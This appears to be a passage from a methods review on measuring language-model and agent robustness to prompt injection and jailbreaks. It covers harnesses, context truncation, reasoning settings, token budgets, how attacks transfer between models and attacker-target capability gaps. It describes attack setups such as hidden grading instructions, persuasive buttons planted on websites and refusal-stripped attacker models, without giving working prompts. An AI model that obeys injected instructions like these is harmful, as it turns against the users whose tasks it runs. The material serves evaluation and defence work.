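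The evidence comes almost entirely from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose results are clearly below the minimum. GPT-5.4's 16.0% is about what we would see if every attack had a 15% chance of success in both harnesses, but it is also compatible with a large protective effect if most of the original successes were repeatable. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano are just as ambiguous.

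Some of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini probably failed because the model had trouble using the new tools. During these replays, it completed only 20.5% of the users' tasks in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI, compared with 62.6% under attack in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over the whole benchmark. GPT-4o-mini had a similar problem with its second harness in WASP. Gemini's results are better evidence that a harness can make attacks less successful without making the agent useless, because Gemini completed 62.2% of the users' tasks in Claude Code.

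Nguyen and colleagues replayed only the successful attacks, which can't show whether one harness is safer overall. An injection that failed in mini-SWE-agent might succeed in Claude Code, perhaps because a different tool shows it to the model. A better experiment would take a random sample of all the attacks, including the failures, and run each several times in both harnesses. Recording whether the model read the injection and whether it tried to follow it would reveal why the attack success rate changed.

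### One shared harness or each provider's own

Evaluators disagree about how to deal with harness effects. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects to benchmarks that test each agent together with its whole software stack, because performance on them cannot be attributed to the model. It tested 14 models in one shared harness, on tasks such as coordinating office services and answering questions about videos. The harness has no prompts, branches or retry rules for particular models, and the paper reports checking that it does not favour any model family.

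*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave each of seven models the kind of tools its provider normally uses. For instance, the two Claude models had a terminal and a text-editing tool, while Gemini 3.8 Flash had seven separate tools for files, searches and commands. The tasks, prompts, computing environment and step limit were the same for every model. Vrdoljak and colleagues argue that using each provider's kind of tools is closer to how providers train and deploy their models than giving every model a terminal. They acknowledge that the tools could account for part of a gap between two models, and they plan to repeat the evaluation with a single shared tool.

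A shared harness removes differences in software, but it can still favour a model that was trained with similar tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another, though untuned models varied much less. Their own results suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 benefits less from a familiar harness. It solved 95.1% of tasks in Claude Code and about 93% in each of the other harnesses, a difference that was not statistically significant.

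To predict which product is easiest to attack, evaluators should run each model in the harness that customers will use, with the usual permission prompts. A company that plans to build its own agent should test the models in its own harness. A shared harness is the better starting point for measuring the effect of capability, because native harnesses vary by provider. If one provider has both the most capable model and the strictest permission rules, evaluators who use native harnesses can't separate the effects of the two.

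The harness can differ even between models in the same family. In Dan and colleagues' main ranking, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code, but Claude Haiku 5.5 ran in mini-SWE-agent. Haiku scored lowest of the four, at 87.2%, so a capability ladder built from these scores would change both the model and the harness at its lowest rung.

### Crossing models with harnesses

A crossed design runs every model in every harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend using at least two models and two harnesses, and keeping the tasks, environment and scoring the same. The following attack success rates (ASRs) are invented, and B is the more capable model.

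| | Shared harness | Provider A's harness | Provider B's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 24% | 18% |
| Model B | 20% | 16% | 6% |

If each model runs only in its own provider's harness, model A's ASR is 24% and model B's is 6%, a gap of 18 points. In the crossed design, replacing model A with model B lowers ASR by 8 points in provider A's harness and by 12 in provider B's, an average of 10. Moving from provider A's harness to provider B's lowers ASR by 6 points for model A and by 10 for model B, an average of 8. So about 10 of the 18 points come from the model and 8 from the harness.

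The table also shows an interaction, because model B gains 4 points more than model A from provider B's harness. This could mean provider B designed its harness and model to work together. In this example, model B is harder to attack in every harness, and only the size of its advantage changes. If the models' ranking reversed between harnesses, the evaluator could say which combinations of model and harness were more secure, but not which model was more secure in general.

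When a provider's harness won't run a competitor's models, the evaluator can run each model in both the shared harness and its own provider's harness. In the example, the gap between the models is 10 points in the shared harness and 18 points in the native ones, so native harnesses widen it by 8 points. This comparison doesn't show whether provider B's harness is better or just suits its own model.

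Each combination of model and harness needs at least one rerun and enough tasks to detect the difference of interest. Liu and Han calculate that, for coding success, an evaluator using 45 tasks would detect a 13-point gap only about half the time, while one using 445 tasks would detect a 5-point gap about 80% of the time. An evaluator with a limited budget can run a few models from different providers in every harness and the rest only in the shared one.

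The design also requires a fixed version of each harness. According to Liu and Han, developers of popular harnesses publish more than two releases a day on average, and most changes affect prompts, tools or context management. If the evaluator tests one model in September and another in October with automatic updates on, the two models may run in different versions of the same harness.

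## Context length, reasoning effort and budgets

Two models in the same harness version can still take in different amounts of text, reason for different lengths of time, and reach a step or spending limit at different points. These differences affect how many attacks a model reads and finishes. Providers often give their more capable models larger context windows and higher prices, so the differences can be confounded with capability.

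### Window, input length, position and use

People use "long context" for four things: the context window, which is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at once; the length of the actual input, which is often much shorter; the position of an injection within that input; and how well a model uses a long input. Models differ in this last ability, which can't be inferred from the size of the window.

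*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well agents use long inputs. In one of its 15 tasks, the agent collects exam dates from a course website and emails into a spreadsheet. The researchers kept the instructions the same but added courses, emails and other records, increasing the text an agent needed to read from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The table shows the share of tasks solved at four of the seven lengths, with 75 test cases at each.

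| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash has by far the largest context window, but GPT-5.2 did better at every length. GPT-5.2 scored below DeepSeek and Kimi at 8,000 tokens but more than three times as high as either at 128,000. A capability score from short exam questions may therefore rank models in the wrong order for a security test with long inputs.

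Poor use of long inputs could make attacks either less or more likely to succeed, and LOCA-bench can't show which because it contains no attacks. A model may overlook an injection in the middle of a long document. But Zeng and colleagues found that models missed more of the user's explicit requirements as the context grew, and a model that loses track of its task may be easier to divert. To check whether a model is overlooking injections, an evaluator can put a harmless fact where the injection would go and ask about it. If the model often misses the fact, a low ASR at that position is weak evidence of resistance.

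### Attacks that fall out of the window

When the text no longer fit in the context window, Zeng and colleagues kept the most recent tokens and dropped the oldest. If an agent with a window of 130,000 tokens has accumulated 160,000, it loses the first 30,000, including any injection there. With a single long document, truncation can delete the attack before the model reads it. During an agent's run, the model usually reads the injection first and loses it later, which leaves fewer steps in which to act on it. The evaluator records a failed attack in both cases. A model with a larger window would face the whole attack and could look less secure for that reason alone.

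Truncation can also increase exposure to injections, because an agent that reopens a file to recover lost information also rereads any injection in it. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 called tools more often than the other models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this largely to the two models' smaller context windows, because the agents had to fetch lost information again.

In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues ran the seven open-weight models with context windows of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens, while most of the closed models had between 128,000 and a million. To rule out truncation, an evaluator can choose inputs that fit the smallest window in the comparison set. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can search the stored requests to check whether each one still contained the injected text.

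### Beginning, middle or end

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hidden instruction to award full marks would raise a model's grades. The researchers, from the Wharton School, ran roughly 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 much longer research papers. They placed the instruction at the beginning, middle or end of each paper, either as one sentence or as a long, forceful paragraph.

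The instructions raised grades by only about 2.6 percentage points on average across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception in the longer papers, where the instructions raised its grades by more than 10 points when placed at the beginning or middle and had no effect at the end. They raised GPT-4o mini's grades by almost 20 points on average, and had the most effect when placed at the end. Testing only the end of each document would have missed Gemini 3 Pro's weakness.

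The longer papers were also by professional researchers and on different subjects, so length may not be what made Gemini 3 Pro vulnerable. *MINE* (2026) describes a better design for isolating length. It takes 694 short texts, each with a question, and expands the text before and after the sentence containing the answer to about 4,000 words in total. The evaluation then tests every model and defence on the same questions with both the short and long versions.

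Position effects also depend on the task. In *LongPIBench* (2026), moving an injection from the front to the end of a long code review raised ASR from 53% to 87%, the opposite of Gemini 3 Pro's pattern. No single position is therefore the hardest test for every model. Of INFUSE's 56 attacks, 50 add the injection at the end of a file or other text, five put it at the beginning and one replaces the text, so a model with Gemini 3 Pro's weakness could look safer on INFUSE than it is.

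An injection can appear at the start of a document but near the end of an agent's context if the agent opens that document last. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) therefore separately varies the source that carries the injection and the position within that source.

### How many injections a model reads

An agent that opens more files and web pages has more chances to meet an attack. Suppose a model complies with 5% of the injected texts it reads. If the readings are independent, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance that it complies at least once:

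1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%

after five readings and

1 − 0.95^20 = 64.2%

after twenty. Now suppose that a more capable model complies with only 2.5% of injected texts but reads twenty of them in the time the first model reads five. Its ASR is 1 − 0.975^20 = 39.7%, compared with 22.6% for the first model. The more capable model is half as likely to comply each time and still much easier to attack over a whole run.

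Independence is a strong assumption. If all twenty texts contain the same instruction, a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again, and the true figure will be closer to the rate for a single reading.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) shows how much exposure can matter. It tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks that each require three tool calls, and put the injection in the result of the first, second or third call.

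| Injection in the result of | Followed | Read but not followed | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool call | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second tool call | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third tool call | 2 | 5 | 13 |

Moving the injection from the first call to the second cut the attack success rate from 60% to 20%, but among runs where the model read the injection, the rate fell only from 12 in 18 (67%) to 4 in 7 (57%). The agent avoided the later attacks mostly by finishing early. The samples are small, and Rashidi inferred exposure from the number of steps, which can be wrong if an agent calls its tools in an unexpected order. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed an injection in the same tasks, partly because it resisted and partly because it used fewer tools.

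The Arena avoided this problem by giving every model a prepared conversation with the injection already in its last part. That makes it a good test of how models respond to an injection they have read, but it doesn't measure how many injections each model would have come across by itself.

### Run length between and within models

In INFUSE, models that took longer over the ordinary tasks tended to have higher ASRs, with a correlation of about 0.50. The exposure effect just described may not be the reason, because Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.00 across 21,532 runs when they subtracted each model's average to compare runs by the same model.

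The second result is evidence against attributing the 0.50 correlation between models to risk added by extra steps. If each step added an independent chance of compromise, a model's longer runs should have ended in compromise more often than its shorter ones, unless something else cancelled the difference. The correlation more likely reflects other differences between the models. For example, a model that is easily confused may both take unnecessary steps and mistake injections for part of its task. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.81 if it is based on the 15 models in the published plot.

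Run length could still matter. The tasks that are easiest to attack may also be short, and pooling all tasks would then hide an effect of length. Following an injection can lengthen a run or end it early. INFUSE also plants one malicious instruction per run, so once the agent has read it, further steps add little exposure. An inbox with twenty poisoned emails could give a different result. Nguyen and colleagues point out that their data don't show what would happen if an agent were forced to take fewer steps.

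Run length may mediate the effect of capability, because a more capable agent may persist where a weaker one gives up, or may finish sooner. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, found that on four of six benchmarks, newer models needed fewer output tokens for the tasks they could solve.

An evaluator who wants to measure the whole effect of capability should let run length vary. In the worked example, comparing the models at twenty readings each would give 64.2% for the less capable model and 39.7% for the more capable one, making the more capable model look safer. Users would instead experience 22.6% and 39.7%, respectively. Evaluators should fix the number of readings only for the narrower question of how models treat an injection once they have read it. Where possible, they should remove differences in run length that they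 created themselves through unequal context windows or spending limits.

### Reasoning on or off

In the Arena, Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with reasoning on, while Sonnet and Opus ran with it off. This makes the fall in ASR from Haiku to Opus harder to interpret. If reasoning helps Haiku resist injections, its ASR without reasoning would be higher and the fall would be steeper. If reasoning makes Haiku easier to attack, the gap between Haiku and Sonnet might disappear.

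Dziemian and colleagues also compared Kimi K2 with and without reasoning directly. They reran 2,449 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model in the competition, and 30% worked on the version with reasoning, compared with 35% on the version without. Some of those attacks had originally succeeded against the reasoning version, which puts it at a disadvantage, so reasoning may reduce attack success by more than these results show. However, the two versions are separate models, so their training may differ as well as their reasoning setting.

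Reasoning had the opposite effect on Alibaba's Qwen-Flash. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) reports that turning reasoning on raised the attack success rate of ordinary injected instructions from 27.1% to 44.3% in travel tasks and from 33.3% to 66.0% in banking tasks. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated injected goals but not at spotting them. If so, the completion rate should have risen more than the attempt rate fell, which an evaluator could check by recording both.

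Reasoning can also make results less predictable. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compares runs that continue from the same situation, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the share of the variation in outcomes that was already settled when the model read the injection was lower by 0.24 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.46). Changing only the sampling settings made almost no difference. The same injection is therefore more likely to succeed in one run and fail in the next when reasoning is on, so evaluators need more repeats. For two of its models, the paper also counts a run as not complying if it used up its token budget while the model was still reasoning. Under this rule, a smaller budget could make reasoning look more protective.

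Reasoning effort is hard to equalize across models. McFadyen and colleagues set it to "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and gave both up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per response. Nguyen and colleagues used each provider's default. Some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash Preview, don't let users switch reasoning off completely. Where possible, it is best to run each model with reasoning on and off, treat the results as two configurations with their own capability scores, and record how many reasoning tokens each one used.

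### Runs that stop early

Every agent test needs some limit on steps, tokens, time or money. In INFUSE, the limits varied by task, from 20 to 60 steps and from $1 to $3 per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of all 19 models, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the cost limit, which cut its runs short, and warn against reading the low rate as robustness. The model's benign utility fits that explanation, since it completed 62.5% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 75% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

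Another measurement casts doubt on Sonnet's low ASR. The program that looked for concrete traces of attacks flagged 11.4% of Sonnet's runs and 8.6% of Haiku's, which reverses the models' order by ASR. Some of those traces may be coincidental, since an agent can create a similar file for legitimate reasons. Without Sonnet, the average ASR of INFUSE's Claude group would be 13.5% instead of 10%, but it would still be the lowest of the six families.

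A dollar limit affects expensive models most. At a hypothetical price of $0.30 per million tokens, $1.50 buys 5 million tokens, but at $3 per million it buys only 500,000. Flagship models usually cost more, so a spending limit can stop them before they read or finish an attack, making it look as if greater capability protects against attacks. A time limit has a similar effect on models with slow servers. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each response and reran every attempt in which a response took longer.

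Evaluators should count runs that hit a limit separately and report a range instead of a single figure, as they should for refusals in hacking tests. If 5 of 100 runs end in a successful attack and another 30 reach the limit before the attack has succeeded or failed, the attack success rate with more time could have been from 5% to 35%. Rerunning those 30 with a higher limit would narrow the range.

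### Token budgets in tests of hacking skill

The best evidence on budgets comes from tests of how well models can attack. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI analysed 71 hacking exercises with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, covered a subset of AISI's exercises. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens before any model solved them, and each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

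AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that tasks which take people longer also require more tokens, so a small token budget removes successes on the longest tasks first. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. AISI estimated the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, that length rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. A low token limit can therefore hide much of the difference between older and newer models and understate how quickly hacking skill rises with capability.

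AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its regular time-horizon estimates. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that this keeps the results comparable, and that without the limit the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. AISI notes that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved almost all of the longest tasks even with the limit, so the upper bounds of its estimates for them are very uncertain. A larger token budget is therefore of little use unless the tasks are also harder.

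It is unclear how far these findings apply to prompt injection. More tokens could help an agent finish an attacker's task or lead it to read more injections, but they could also give it time to notice that something is wrong. An evaluator therefore can't assume that attack success rate rises with the budget as hacking success does.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or equal saturation

A fair comparison could give each model the same number of tokens, the same amount of money, or as large a budget as it can make use of. The choice can change which model scores higher. In this invented example, model A costs $1 per million tokens and model B costs $10. The percentages are the share of hacking tasks each model solves.

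| Tokens per attempt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 20% |
| 10 million | 36% | 40% |
| 100 million | 36% | 60% |

When both models get the same number of tokens, A leads at 1 million and B leads at 10 million. A budget of $10 per attempt buys 10 million tokens for A but only 1 million for B, so A leads by 36% to 20%. At $100 per attempt, B leads by 40% to 36%. If each model runs until it stops improving, A reaches 36% and B reaches at least 60%.

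Giving each model the same number of tokens is the best default for studying capability, because prices don't affect the comparison. The match is only approximate, since providers divide text into tokens differently. A larger problem is that testing at one budget gives only one point on each model's curve of performance against budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at matched budgets over a wide range.

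Comparing models at equal cost suits questions about what a buyer or attacker can afford. Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises once extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that would fail anyway, so the lowest point suggests an economical budget. However, the cost per success can change suddenly if a provider cuts its prices.

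Equal saturation comes closest to measuring what each model can do, but someone has to decide when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues calculate

(score at the full budget − score at half the budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, and call growth weak if this is below 1 percentage point. Their hacking exercises had 71 tasks with five attempts each. One extra success in the second half of the budget would give a gain of 0.94 points, which counts as weak, while two would give 1.87 and count as continued growth. The rule is therefore very sensitive to chance. It also can't give a final score to any of the ten models in those exercises, since all were still improving at 50 million tokens.

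For tests of injection resistance, a practical compromise is to give every model the same token limit, set high enough that very few runs reach it, and to report the share of runs that do for each model. If raising the limit changes neither the attack success rate nor benign utility, the original limit was probably high enough.

A single set of runs can give results for several token budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each attempt had used when it succeeded, then used those counts to work out the results for smaller budgets. This works only if the model would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. When Zeng and colleagues kept GPT-5.2 updated on how much context it had left, its average run grew from 141,000 to 617,000 tokens. If the model can see its remaining budget, each budget needs its own runs.

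## How the attacks were made, and against which models

Even with equal budgets, a comparison is unfair if the attacks suit some models better than others. Attackers try their attacks on particular models and usually keep the attacks that work. If those models are weak, the attacks may miss the weaknesses of stronger ones. If the models used to develop the attacks all come from one provider, that provider's other models may do badly because they share the weaknesses the attackers found.

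### Reusing attacks from the Arena

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues measured transfer, which is how often an attack that worked on one model (its source) also worked on another. They took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran them on 15 models. These were the 13 from the competition plus Gemini 3 Pro and the version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Four models that can't process images received only 2,449 of the attacks.

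The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. The 276 attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% on Opus. An evaluator who used only the Qwen attacks would conclude that Opus was practically immune, although participants had broken it in 13 scenarios.

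Using only the 44 Opus attacks would cause the opposite mistake, because it could make Opus look about as easy to break as many of the other models, even though Opus had the lowest ASR in the competition. Attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on their source model, but at least half of those from the Claude and GPT models worked again.

Attacks may also transfer better within a model family. Attacks transferred from Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones to succeed on Opus more than 10% of the time, while those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time. This could be because Claude models share weaknesses. However, attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't exceed 10% either, so it may matter more that Sonnet is hard to break, which makes the attacks that work on it strong.

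Most of the 2,679 attacks were developed against models that were easy to break. Of these attacks, 344 were developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 against Opus. Opus's attack success rate (ASR) on the whole set was 2.5%, or about 67 successes, and at least 22 of those came from the 44 attacks developed against it. Without those 44 attacks, its ASR would be at most about 1.7%.

The models also ranked differently on the fixed set. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest to attack in the competition, but its ASR on the fixed set was 45%, below Qwen3 VL (53%) and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). The limit of nine attacks per scenario may be part of the reason, because it stops a few scenarios where attacks succeed very often from dominating the set, and Gemini had been especially weak in the scenarios with a computer screen.

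Models added later have an advantage because none of the attacks were developed against them. Gemini 3 Pro had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This advantage can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 344 attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked on it again, its ASR on the rest would still be about 37%. However, people attacking Gemini 3 Pro directly might find weaknesses that the existing attacks miss.

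### How the mix of sources changes a ranking

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found a similar asymmetry. They planted persuasive texts, each with a button or link, in copies of six popular websites, and counted an attack as successful if the agent clicked. They ran all six models on the same 630 tests, which paired each of 18 user tasks with each of 35 texts. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

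This asymmetry arises because far more injections worked on DeepSeek-R1 (273) than on GPT-5 (80). The 71 that worked on both are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The size of the overlap is more informative, because it is twice what we would expect if the two models had failed independently (80 × 273 ÷ 630, or about 35). The same injections therefore tend to work on both models.

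In the Arena, each source had its own attacks, so success counts alone can't explain the result there. Against the same target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, attacks from Opus succeeded at least 44% of the time, while those from Qwen3 VL succeeded only 1% of the time.

The following table shows how TRAP's ranking depends on which injections an evaluator keeps. We calculate the last column from the published transfer rates, weighting the other five models equally as sources and leaving out the target's own attacks.

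| Model | All 630 injections | Those that worked on GPT-5 | Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1 | Equal weight per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 88.8% | – | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 78.8% | 53.5% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27% | 81.2% | 47.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 90.0% | 39.2% | 61.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 73.8% | 29.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | – | 26.0% | 41.9% |

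Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the third most secure model on the full set of injections, but the easiest to attack with the 80 that worked on GPT-5. Of those 80, 77 used a button instead of a link, and Claude's failures were also mostly on buttons (113 of 128). Testing only on those 80 therefore removes nearly all the links, which Claude handled well. The gap between Claude and Gemini (72 successful attacks against 63) could also partly be chance, because the sample is so small.

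If an evaluator draws some attacks from GPT-5's failures and the rest from DeepSeek's, the mix determines whether Claude or Gemini looks easier to attack, even though neither model changes. Claude looks easier to attack than Gemini if more than about 56% of the attacks come from GPT-5's failures, and harder if fewer do.

Weighting the sources equally restores the order of the full set. An evaluator with a collection of successful attacks can do the same if the collection records each attack's source. Equal weighting won't help if all the sources are old or easy to break, because the collection may contain no attacks strong enough to work on the best models.

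### Fixed sets, adaptive attackers and competitions

A fixed attack set takes few resources to run, is repeatable, and exposes every model to the same attacks, but it goes out of date. Dziemian and colleagues warn that newer attacks can easily break defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. They gave each participating lab the successful attacks on its own models, which could help the lab train later models to resist them. If they reused those attacks, models trained this way might do better than models from labs that had never received any.

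An adaptive attacker reads a model's responses and revises the attack for that model. This makes it easier to find weaknesses that other models don't share, and no model gains an advantage just from being new. Adaptive attacks take more resources, and evaluators have to decide what counts as equal effort across models. They can give every target the same number of tries, the same attacker and the same time limit. The number of tries is the easiest to check, but ten tries by an expert test a model harder than ten by a beginner.

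Human competitions find attacks that automated systems miss, but the organisers have little control over how much effort each participant puts in or how many attempts each model receives. In the Arena, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 12,000.

Some evidence suggests that the Arena's ranking didn't result from attackers giving some models more attention than others. Most models had between 130 and 160 participants, and those with more participants didn't have clearly higher ASRs. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts. But the participants' skill may still have differed between models. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group of near-duplicates, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had never tried a particular model, its ASR might have been lower.

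Uneven effort matters more when evaluators count the scenarios in which a model was broken at least once, because an extra attempt can raise that count but never lower it. Attackers broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Opus in 13, but they made about 63% more attempts against Gemini. An evaluator can make this comparison fairer by randomly drawing the same number of attempts for each model and scenario, then counting again.

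### The capability gap between attacker and target

When a language model writes the attacks, its own capability affects the result. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this effect in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used 22 open-weight models as attackers and 29 models as targets, including closed models such as OpenAI's o3. The attackers used four automated jailbreak methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request. For each pair, the researchers kept the attack success rate (ASR) of the most successful method.

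Panfilov and colleagues first removed refusals from the attacker models so that a refusal would not be mistaken for inability. They checked that this changed no attacker's MMLU-Pro score by more than 4 percentage points. They also gave every target the same system prompt. An attacker's average attack success rate (ASR) rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score, with a correlation of at least 0.84.

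To describe both models' capability with one number, Panfilov and colleagues used the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)).

The logit is 0 at 50%, and it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while a rise from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. This reflects the idea that the last few points on a benchmark are harder to gain. The capability gap is the difference between the two models' logits:

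gap = logit(attacker's MMLU-Pro score) − logit(target's MMLU-Pro score).

They then fitted a straight line to the logit of the ASR:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *k* determines how quickly ASR changes with the gap, and *b* sets the ASR when both models are equally capable. An ASR of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so the researchers moved these values slightly towards 50% before fitting.

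The median line across most of the targets has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. For an attacker that scores 62% on MMLU-Pro, like the strongest one in the study, the line predicts an ASR of about 68% on a target that scores 40%, 31% on one that scores 62%, and 9% on one that scores 80%.

A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A very weak attacker will therefore fail on nearly every target, and a very strong one will succeed on nearly all of them, which can hide real differences between the targets. Evaluators can avoid this by using several attackers, including at least one about as capable as the strongest target.

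### Are more capable targets harder to attack?

Panfilov and colleagues fitted the formula separately for each target. The target's capability is constant within each fit, so *k* measures only the effect of the attacker's capability. The target's score shifts the whole line, and *b* can absorb that shift. Evidence that capability protects targets therefore has to come from comparing different targets.

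Panfilov and colleagues also made that comparison, using the highest ASR that any attacker reached on each target. This ASR fell as the target's MMLU-Pro score rose, and a fitted curve accounted for 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83). However, the fit leaves out four early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2), which all scored 40% or less on MMLU-Pro and were much harder to attack than the curve predicts. Leaving them out makes the link between capability and security look stronger.

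These four may be exceptions, since Llama 2 models are known to refuse even some harmless requests, Llama 3 8B appears to have had special training against attacks, and later Llama models follow the general trend. But if safety training can outweigh capability in these models, it could also affect the other 25. The closed models may resist attacks because their providers did more safety training.

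The shared system prompt can't remove differences in training, and because it came from Llama 2, it may have suited three of the excluded models especially well. Panfilov and colleagues advise caution when comparing targets from different families. They considered giving all the targets the same safety training, but judged it too expensive and unlike how companies deploy models.

The most capable targets also faced fewer attacks. To save money, the researchers skipped two of the four methods on closed models and ran a third method with only the strongest attackers. Because each target's result is the highest ASR found, running fewer attacks can lower it but not raise it. The two skipped methods did worse than the others overall but better on targets that were hard to break, so skipping them may have made the closed models look safer.

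The capability scores aren't fully comparable either. Panfilov and colleagues tested the open-weight models without step-by-step reasoning, but took the closed models' scores from a public leaderboard or the providers. Those scores may come from runs with reasoning.

Better evidence is that a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for Google's and OpenAI's closed models, which were not used in the fit. But the researchers had curves for several families, and Qwen2.5's predicted those results best. The curve for Llama 3 was noticeably different. The test would be more convincing if they had chosen the family before seeing the results.

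Panfilov and colleagues also forecast that human attackers will become less successful as models improve. They represent a person by a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%, although they acknowledge that people learn from earlier attacks and reuse what works. The forecast also depends on how the target's capability affects success, and their evidence for this effect is much weaker than their evidence for the effect of the attacker's capability.

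### Single messages and longer conversations

In a single-turn test, the attacker sends one message and a judge scores the reply. In a multi-turn test, the attacker continues the conversation and can respond to a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared the two for 15 closed models. They work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models are vulnerable. Each model received 2,006 single messages, and the multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks in total. The table shows seven of the models.

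| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

The models rank very differently by attack success rate (ASR) in single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning are equally easy to attack with single messages, but in longer conversations they have the lowest and highest ASRs of all 15 models, respectively. More capable models did not always have lower ASRs. GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn ASR of 25%, about twice that of the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini (12%) and Nano (13%).

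We can't attribute all of these changes to conversation length. An attacker with several turns could always stop after the first, so extra turns alone shouldn't make a model much harder to break. Yet ASR was 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn test for all three Nova models. The two tests probably also differed in their harmful requests or in how they worded them. Cisco's team deliberately included single messages with a high success rate. If these had worked mainly on models similar to Nova, they would exaggerate Nova's single-turn weakness.

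Small differences in the multi-turn results may be noise. There were about 97 conversations per model, with nearly five attacks in each, and attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. Conley and Chang caution that the order could change with new runs or more attacks.

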